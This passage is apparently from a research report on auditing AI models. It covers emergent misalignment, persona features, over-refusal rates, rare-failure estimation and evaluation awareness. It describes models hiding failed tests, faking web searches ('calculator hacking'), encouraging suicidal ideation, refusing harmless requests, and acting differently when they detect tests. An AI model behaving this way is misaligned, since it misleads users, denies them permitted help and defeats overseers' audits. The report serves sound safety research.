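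The researchers also used the same vectors to measure changes caused by training. When they trained models on math problems with wrong answers, the models became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Steering against the vectors afterward reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Steering toward the bad traits during training worked better, apparently because the models no longer had to change to fit the data. The researchers also used the vectors to find examples in a large collection of real conversations that would strengthen a trait, including some that neither people nor a language model judge had found suspicious.

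These results are good evidence that broad traits have usable directions, but not that each trait is a single thing. According to Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, the "evil" vector breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A model that manipulates people politely might therefore get only a moderate score for evil.

The extraction examples can also bias the direction toward common forms of a trait. Suppose 95% of the dishonest examples are flattering lies in chats and 5% are false reports at the end of long tasks. If the network represents these with perpendicular directions of equal length, the difference of means is 0.95 times the flattery direction plus 0.05 times the false-report direction. Its cosine similarity to the false-report direction is about 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

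An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the direction separated flattery perfectly and did no better than chance on false reports, a test with the same 95-to-5 mix would give an AUROC of about 0.975. The auditor therefore needs to hold out whole kinds of context as well as individual examples, and report the result for each kind.

### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

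The best evidence for auditing aggregate values is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect from training on wrong answers in other narrow areas.

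Fine-tuning on insecure code affected much more than code, which suggests that the heuristics behind a model's values are connected. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the connection. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into features and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Several were more active in the misaligned models. Steering the original model with one of these, feature 10, was the most effective way to make it misaligned, and suppressing feature 10 reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

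The researchers then looked at what else activated feature 10. In GPT-4o's pretraining data, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chats, it activated on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially ones that tried to change the character the assistant was playing. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning on insecure code had apparently strengthened a character that the model could already represent, along with that character's other traits.

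The effect also occurs beyond insecure code and GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, after fine-tuning on various artificial datasets, and in models that had no safety training. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), examined four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

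An auditor who measured such a feature in one context could therefore learn something about many others. But steering may push a feature much harder than any ordinary prompt would, so although the 62% figure shows that the feature can cause misbehavior, it is weak evidence of how often it does so in normal use.

One harmful feature is also only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most in the misaligned models. Turning several of them back up could re-align a model, but turning many of these down in the original model did little to misalign it. An auditor who watches only the toxic persona feature could miss a model that has lost some of its helpful dispositions without gaining much of the harmful one.

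A model with conditional misalignment misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its bad training data, so a low average reading on ordinary prompts can't rule out the problem. A rise in the toxic feature across many contexts is a strong warning sign, but the absence of a rise is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### The Assistant Axis

A broader approach is to map the characters a model can play and find where its usual one sits among them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. They combined each instruction with each of 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 responses per role.

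A language model judged how fully each response took on the role, and the researchers dropped responses that fell short. They then averaged the activations from the remaining responses to get a vector for each role, sometimes with separate vectors for full and partial role-play. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, showed that 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the vectors.

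The main direction was very similar in all three models (pairwise correlations above 0.92). Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The model's default character, the Assistant, was 0.03 from the professional end on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles. On the other directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

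Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a simpler difference of means:

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average of all full role-play vectors)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering toward the Assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behavior. Nearly the same main directions of variation existed before chat training in Gemma, the only model where this comparison was possible.

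The most useful finding for an auditor is that a model's position along the axis changes within a conversation. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature, tended to move it away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal ideation. Lu and colleagues reduced such harm by capping activations, which means pulling them back whenever they leave the normal range along the axis. Capping did not degrade the models' capabilities.

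Ordinary use consists largely of coding and how-to questions, so an average over it would put these models safely at the Assistant end, and a dangerous conversation would hardly change the result. A running measurement would be much more informative, because the auditor could see when a conversation begins to leave the usual range.

A model can also stay close to the Assistant and still have bad values, because the axis measures distance from the model's default character, and that character may have faults. For example, a coding agent that hides failed tests might be in character as an assistant that likes to look competent. Since coding keeps models near the Assistant end of the axis, this kind of concealment probably won't show up as drift.

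The map also leaves out most of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. The directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of it. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. That is plausible, but an auditor can't assume it contains nothing relevant to values.

### The persona selection model

These findings fit a more general theory set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026). A language model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people and characters, which requires learning how they think and behave. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, an auditor can predict much of an AI system's behavior from the Assistant's traits.

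According to the theory, emergent misalignment occurs because malicious people are more likely than helpful experts to slip insecure code into someone's project, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. But if the user asks for insecure code during training, writing it is no longer evidence of malice. In experiments, models trained on the same code with such a request did not become broadly misaligned.

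Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect that audits of a model's internals will remain workable:

- **Familiar causes.** Dangerous behavior should come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which leaves auditors with fewer possibilities to consider.
- **Reused representations.** The model should represent its own deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text. Auditors can then use that text to find the relevant activations.
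- **Active traits.** If the model is selecting a character as it runs, the character's traits may be active at that moment, as they were in the emergent misalignment experiments.

If this is right, an auditor can list worrying traits, build a probe for each and watch for activity. Anthropic already does this in audits before it releases a model. The argument is strongest for traits that are common in human writing and weaker for habits picked up from specialized training, such as passing software tests without fixing the code.

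Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask worn by an alien agent with its own goals, often drawn as a tentacled monster called a "shoggoth". At the other, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, the network may have learned a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and the switching could serve a purpose that none of the characters has.

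Their example of switching is especially relevant to fragmentation. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob isn't lying because he doesn't know the answer, and Alice isn't lying because she isn't the one answering. A probe for deception might detect none in either character, even though the system as a whole is misleading the user. To catch this, an auditor would have to study what causes the switch.

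In one of their experiments, preferences appeared outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless math problem and a request to help poison a city's water. When asked only to continue the user's text, the model had an 88% probability of writing that the coin landed on the math problem and a 1% probability of writing that it landed on the poisoning request. The bias appeared across many variations but not in the version of the model that had only learned to predict text. It could mean that the network itself has preferences, or just that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

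Marks and colleagues also point out that current tools may be biased toward evidence for their theory. Representations that a network reuses from its original training may be easier to interpret than ones it develops later. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which under 1% of features were specific to the later training, but that figure includes only features the tool could find, and even a few features could matter a lot.

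They expect that scaling up later training much further could give models more room to develop goals outside any persona. They hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially increased that training. This is mildly encouraging, but it is an impression rather than a measurement.

### Labeling a direction correctly

Researchers choose the name of a direction, and the name can suggest more than the evidence supports. In *The Value Axis*, for example, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-8B from conversations about reward and found that it tracked the model's confidence in what it was doing. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how well things are likely to go from here. An auditor who took it to mean "what the model values" would misinterpret the direction.

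The researchers generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player rewrites after working out the criterion and compared the activations before and after the word or mark that meets it. They averaged the differences to get the value axis. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated "before" from "after" activations with an AUROC above 0.95.

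The axis also worked outside the game. On competition math problems, values along it were higher when the model judged its answer correct, and they dropped just before the model changed course with a word like "Wait". Steering toward high value made the model reconsider less often, and steering toward low value had the opposite effect. In programming, high-value steering produced shorter code with fewer comments.

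Jiang and colleagues then tested the axis on preferences they had created by training 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The models chose the preferred word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterward. The value axis ranked that word highest in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterward. The axis responded to the new preference, but an auditor using it to guess the favorite word would usually have been wrong.

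Another direction from the same conversations, the "boundary" axis, influenced the model's choices more effectively. It comes from comparing the paragraph written just after the first positive feedback with the one written just before it. When the researchers steered the words for one option in the user's prompt along this axis, the model's rate of choosing that option rose from 37.7% to 44.1%. Steering along the value axis did not raise the rate. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis represents something like how good an option is, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its current approach.

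Both directions come from rewarded behavior, and an auditor could have called either one "what the model wants". The held-out test wouldn't have distinguished them, because it used new criteria in the same game. An experiment in which confidence and desirability predicted different results did distinguish them. An auditor testing a supposed honesty direction should also use cases where competing explanations predict different results, for example cases in which an honest report is hesitant and a dishonest one is confident.

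### Inferring values from behavior

Auditors can also try to summarize a model's values without looking inside it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that would explain the model's behavior. Many reward functions can usually explain the same behavior, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over them instead of picking one.

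Their main experiments used small language models trained to produce less toxic text. For each prompt, they took a short continuation *o*⁺ from the trained model and another, *o*⁻, from the original. They converted each continuation into a list of numerical features, φ(*o*), and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(*o*) = θ · φ(*o*)

P(*o*⁺ ≻ *o*⁻) = σ( α θ · [φ(*o*⁺) − φ(*o*⁻)] )

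Here θ is the list of weights, α is a fixed scale and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The method starts with a broad bell curve over possible weights and narrows it as comparisons come in. It produces a most likely value for each weight and a measure of uncertainty.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 77.3% of pairs, and it separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUROC of 0.916. On a separate helpfulness task, it ranked 72.9% of pairs correctly. Bou and colleagues also retrained the original Llama-3.2-1B model with the inferred reward, and it became about as non-toxic as a model trained with the real reward. When the reward was inferred from only the first fifth of the data, however, the retrained model produced evasive gibberish.

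When the researchers added irrelevant marker words to some prompts, high uncertainty estimates identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score. An auditor could use these estimates to spot unfamiliar inputs on which the inferred reward isn't reliable.

All of this assumes there is one reward function to find. The formula for R includes the continuation but not the prompt, so the weights can't change with context. The switching agent, for example, discloses failures in short chats and hides them at the end of long tasks. Suppose 95% of the comparisons come from chats and the rest from the ends of long tasks, α is 1, and the only feature is accuracy, which differs by 1 between the two reports in every pair. The best-fitting weight satisfies σ(θ) = 0.95, so θ is about 2.94. This weight describes an agent that prefers accurate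 reporting 95% of the time in every context, while the real agent prefers it 100% of the time in chats and 0% of the time at the end of long tasks.

More data would only make the auditor more confident in this wrong description. With a weak starting assumption, the uncertainty in θ is about ±0.15 after 1,000 comparisons and about ±0.05 after 10,000. The distribution can't have separate peaks for chats and long tasks, because these assumptions together always give a single peak.

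Bou and colleagues treat narrowing uncertainty as evidence that they are resolving the ambiguity, and suggest that widening would reveal conflicts in the data. But in their setup, once the fit has converged, each new comparison can only narrow the distribution, even if the comparisons conflict. An auditor worried about fragmentation should fit each context separately, as in the test with rankings, and check whether θ changes. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their linear reward is restrictive and leave audits of multiple objectives to future work.

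### Breaking a reward into several objectives

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) comes closer to listing separate values. Its system, Obj-Disco, explains the training reward as a weighted sum of objectives written in plain English. Obj-Disco needs that reward and copies of the model saved at several points during training, so outside auditors often couldn't use it.

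Obj-Disco builds its list one objective at a time. It samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which the current list explains the reward worst. A language model examines how the responses to these prompts changed over training and proposes new objectives. The system picks the one that most improves the explanation of the reward, then checks that other language models can score it consistently and that it follows a predictable trend over training. Finally, it estimates a weight for each objective.

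The researchers tested whether Obj-Disco could reveal a harmful incentive in a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, it returned objectives for specific and clear advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. Asking a language model to list objectives from a sample of responses never found one. Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts found one in 32.4% of runs, which suggests that looking for poorly explained cases helps, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

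A single run misses the problem about 41% of the time. If runs are independent, three would all miss it about 7% of the time, so the analysis is well worth repeating. Chen and colleagues note that different runs can return different lists. One run's list included both an objective to reduce endorsement of harmful activities and an objective to use more prejudiced language.

If the reward depends on context, Obj-Disco might do better than the single reward function in *The Alignment Auditor*. A context that makes up 5% of the data would supply about five of every 100 sampled prompts. If the current list of objectives explained those prompts badly, all five would probably be among the 25 that the language model examines. The model might then propose "appear finished at the end of long tasks". But a context that accounts for one prompt in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample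 of 100. The method is also designed to look for systematic trends rather than isolated outliers.

The weights are hard to interpret for the same reason. Permissiveness about illegal acts had a weight of only 0.08, which could mean a slight push in every conversation, or a push of 1.6 in 5% of conversations and none in the rest (0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08). The two cases would call for very different responses, and the auditor can't tell them apart without estimating the weight in each context.

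Obj-Disco also describes the reward, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. Chen and colleagues partly address this by training new models on the objectives they discovered. These models consistently earned more than 90% of the original reward. This is good evidence that the lists capture the main incentives, but the reward figure is another average, and a model could match it while behaving very differently in a rare context.

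### What to report besides the mean

Suppose a coding agent has a disposition to seem competent, and an auditor measures how much it improves or worsens the accuracy of the agent's reports. In 95% of contexts, mostly short chats, the disposition makes the agent check its work, an effect of +0.8. In the other 5%, at the end of long tasks, it makes the agent hide serious failures, an effect of −4. The mean is

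0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.76 − 0.20 = +0.56

An auditor who reported only this mean would rate the disposition favorably, and would give the same rating to one that had an effect of +0.56 in every context and never caused a serious failure. The mean would stay positive until long tasks made up a sixth of all contexts.

It would also change without any change in the agent. If customers began using the agent more for long tasks, so that these rose from 5% to 30% of contexts, the mean would fall from +0.56 to −0.64. A more useful report would look like this:

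| What to report | Result for this agent |
|---|---|
| Mean effect | +0.56 |
| Contexts behind the mean | 95% short chats, 5% long tasks |
| Share of contexts with a harmful effect | 5% |
| Mean effect in those contexts | −4 |
| Mean if long tasks rise to 30% of use | −0.64 |

The auditor should also report how many contexts they sampled and how they chose them. A random sample of 20 would contain no long tasks about 36% of the time, and every result would then be a reassuring +0.8. For each kind of context, the report should give the held-out accuracy and steering effect of any direction in the activations, and how well any values inferred from choices predict choices in that kind of context.

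The mean is still useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same contexts. If a new version scores much higher on a toxic persona feature in every context, the developer has good reason to stop and investigate. If the mean stays level, the developer should still check the separate contexts before concluding that nothing has changed. If the auditor has no measurements for long tasks, the report should list the effect of those tasks as unknown, even when the mean has a small margin of error.

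## Auditing by testing behavior across many contexts

An auditor can also test what a model does in as many relevant contexts as possible, without asking what it values. This suits a fragmented model because the method doesn't assume that the same priorities apply everywhere. The switching agent hides failed tests only in long tasks, so even a handful of long tasks would expose it. But someone has to think of including them, or find a procedure that includes them without being told to.

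### How SURF searches for failures

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such procedure, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). SURF looks for normally useful behaviors that appear in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. It needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

The auditor starts with a rubric that describes a behavior and when it is appropriate. SURF also needs a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model. The search then repeats four steps:

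1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes a prompt to fit each set.
2. The model under audit answers the prompts.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 should mean a failure that a user would clearly find unwarranted.
4. SURF adds the results to a replay buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts so far, and uses the buffer to decide which attributes to draw next.

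The weight of an attribute *a* is the total score of the prompts in the buffer that used it:

w(*a*) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[*a* ∈ Aⱼ]

Here sⱼ is the score of prompt *j*, Aⱼ is its set of attributes, and the bracket equals 1 if *a* is in the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts. One scored 90 and had the attributes "yes-or-no question" and "arithmetic", one scored 60 and had "yes-or-no question" and "in Russian", and one scored 30 and had "arithmetic" and "about cars". The weights are 150 for yes-or-no questions, 120 for arithmetic, 60 for Russian and 30 for cars. SURF draws each attribute with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights, 360, so the chance that it draws "yes-or-no question" next is about 42%.

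Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate runs settle on different kinds of prompts, so Murray and colleagues typically do 15 runs in parallel. Multiple runs are important because an attribute that isn't in the buffer has a weight of 0, so after the first round each run can only reuse attributes it has already tried. With 360 prompts and at most five attributes per prompt, each run is limited to 1,800 attributes.

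### What SURF found

Murray and colleagues searched seven models for five behaviors. For each combination they kept 75 prompts and reported the percentage that led to a violation:

| Behavior | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
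| Unneeded math | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These percentages describe prompts that SURF found by searching for failures, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. Fifteen runs of ten rounds each would produce 54,000 prompts, and the table would describe only the 75 that SURF kept. A figure of 100% could therefore mean that as few as 1 in 720 of the prompts the search produced caused a failure. Low figures are also ambiguous because, as Murray and colleagues note, models may really be better at knowing when to use math, or SURF may be worse at finding the exceptions.

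The failures were repeatable, however. In nine experiments, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts, wrote 20 variations of each and sampled 100 answers to every variation. Except in math, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording the prompts reduced it only slightly.

A model's behavior can depend on a single word in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to reject correct sums, sometimes giving the same sum as the correction. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in many different ways, 20 times each. It answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. An auditor who used only the "Is it true" wording would have concluded that Haiku doesn't make this mistake.

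When Murray and colleagues added the long system prompt that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. An auditor should therefore test a model with the instructions and tools it will have in use. SURF also tests only single answers, so in this form it could not detect an agent that hides failures at the end of a long task, however many rounds it ran.

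### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A rate that high would mean a million failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

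OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, before its release, redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. An automated monitor rated any misaligned behavior from 1 to 4. It never gave a 4, the rating for an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor never misses such an action, the upper bound is about 55 such actions per million tasks. If the monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

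It is easy to write tests that aren't independent. An auditor might get to 3,000 tests by writing 20 variations of each of 150 prompts. If the model always treats variations of a prompt alike, the auditor has only 150 independent tests, and the bound is 2%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. Suppose 5% of an agent's sessions are long tasks. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would include about 150 of them, so even after a clean result, the agent could still fail in up to 2% of long tasks. A context that makes up 0.1% of sessions would appear about three times, and its bound would be 63%. The auditor can tighten these bounds by running more tests in rare contexts and reporting each bound separately, but only for contexts the auditor has thought to separate.

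### Why nobody can test every combination

A pool of 1,000 attributes contains about 8.25 trillion different sets of five. Testing each set with one prompt would take about 261 years at 1,000 prompts a second, and one prompt is weak evidence of how the system handles a set. The 54,000 prompts in the earlier example would cover less than one set in 100 million.

An auditor can set the smaller target of testing every pair of attributes. A set of 1,000 attributes has 499,500 pairs, and a prompt with five attributes contains ten pairs, so about 50,000 well-chosen prompts might be enough. Testing every combination of three would take at least 16.6 million prompts.

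SURF avoids most of this work by following partial successes. If yes-or-no questions and arithmetic each make a wrong contradiction a little more likely, both will gain weight and SURF will soon combine them. SURF has much less to guide it if neither attribute has any effect alone, as would happen with a coding agent that hides failures only when a task is long and nobody is reviewing it. In a pool of 1,000 attributes, a random set of five contains a given pair about once in 50,000 draws. The first rounds of 15 runs together contain 5,400 prompts, so there is about a 10% chance that any of them includes the pair.

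### Drawing contexts from real use

Auditors can also take contexts from real users, who produce combinations that no auditor would think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. It uses the share of these answers that show a given misbehavior as its forecast of how often that misbehavior will occur after release.

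A test of this method used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a misbehavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They beat that assumption mainly for the misbehaviors whose rates changed most.

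The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect match, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The surrounding software is part of the context too, and simulating it slightly wrong can nearly remove a behavior even when the conversations are realistic, as they were here.

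Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough estimate. But neither source helps much with the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

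### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a common prompt causes it only once in thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how easily ordinary testing misses the second kind. They gave small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

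Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than they tested. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. Let Q(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, they assume that for large *n*

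−log Q(*n*) = C · *n*^(−*k*)

where C and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be 2.67 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top one in 100,000, which would then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time.

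Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These are good results for a hard problem, but they never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

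Their method needs good estimates of small probabilities, which require many samples if the model is simply tested repeatedly. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They steer the model toward harmful answers, sample from the steered version, and correct for how much more often it produces such answers. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the steered model would. For example, if half of the steered model's answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate for the original model is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

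The steered model has to fail in the same ways as the original, though. If it almost never shows one of the original's ways of failing, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by adjusting the model's weights while checking that a few samples don't dominate the estimate. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion, but in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. For their rarest events in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building a second one, and keep shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

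All three methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, but the risk from rare prompts is harder to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for rare inputs often find no trigger for the rarest targets, so their estimate drops to zero. An auditor who sees such a zero knows only that the search failed and can't conclude that the model is safe.

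The risk can also differ enormously between prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewrites, the estimate was 19%. They could forecast the worst case among unseen prompts quite accurately, but they divided the rewrites at random, so most of the unseen prompts were probably rewrites of requests that also appeared in the test set.

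### When a new context activates a different disposition

Forecasts like these extend a trend in the failures the auditor has measured. This is reasonable if the same disposition also causes the more extreme failures. But in a fragmented model, an untested context may activate a disposition that did not influence any of the tests.

Suppose the probabilities in the earlier example (10⁻⁶ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top one in 1,000) describe how often a coding agent hides a failed test. If that trend continued, only about one session in 2.4 billion would make the agent hide failures more than half the time. Now suppose that one session in 50,000 is an unattended job with a deadline minutes away, and that this combination makes the agent hide every failure. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 98% chance of including no such job. An auditor relying on the trend would then expect the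 agent to usually hide failures in fewer than one of a billion sessions, but it would do so in about 20,000.

The calculation could give this answer even if every step were correct. In the formula for weighted dispositions, a disposition whose weight gᵢ(*x*) is zero in every tested context does not affect the results, so no statistical method can extrapolate it from them. Forecasting is more reliable for something like a fixed style of jailbreak, because a million prompts are mostly variations on the first thousand.

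Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that grading a fixed collection of answers can miss failures in the answers the model would write itself. Razeghi bounds how much such an audit can miss using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The same reasoning applies to contexts. If 10% of real sessions are of a kind that the test never produces, a model could pass every test and still fail in that 10%.

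Long tasks make this gap hard to close because the model's own earlier actions become part of its context. When OpenAI replays a conversation, the new model writes only the final answer, and the earlier ones come from an older model. Williams and colleagues found that this caused only modest errors in chat, but they warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model gained substantially new abilities or tools. Old conversations contain few situations in which those would matter.

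### Being tested is a context too

A model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested, as it did in the small model that Santos-Grueiro trained. More tests of the same kind won't reveal this dependence. Researchers call a model's recognition of such signs evaluation awareness.

Current models can recognize most tests when asked. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each was a test. It answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of sessions from every group of traditional tests, but for only 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". However, a model that can answer this question may not be considering it while it works. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions from such tests, depending on the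 group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models mention being tested more often. In tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The figure rose to 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models. It also says that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words. In October 2025, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognized them as tests.

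How much this changes behavior is far less certain. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. This is decent evidence that Astra's improvement on these tasks didn't come from awareness it put into words, but it can't rule out unspoken awareness.

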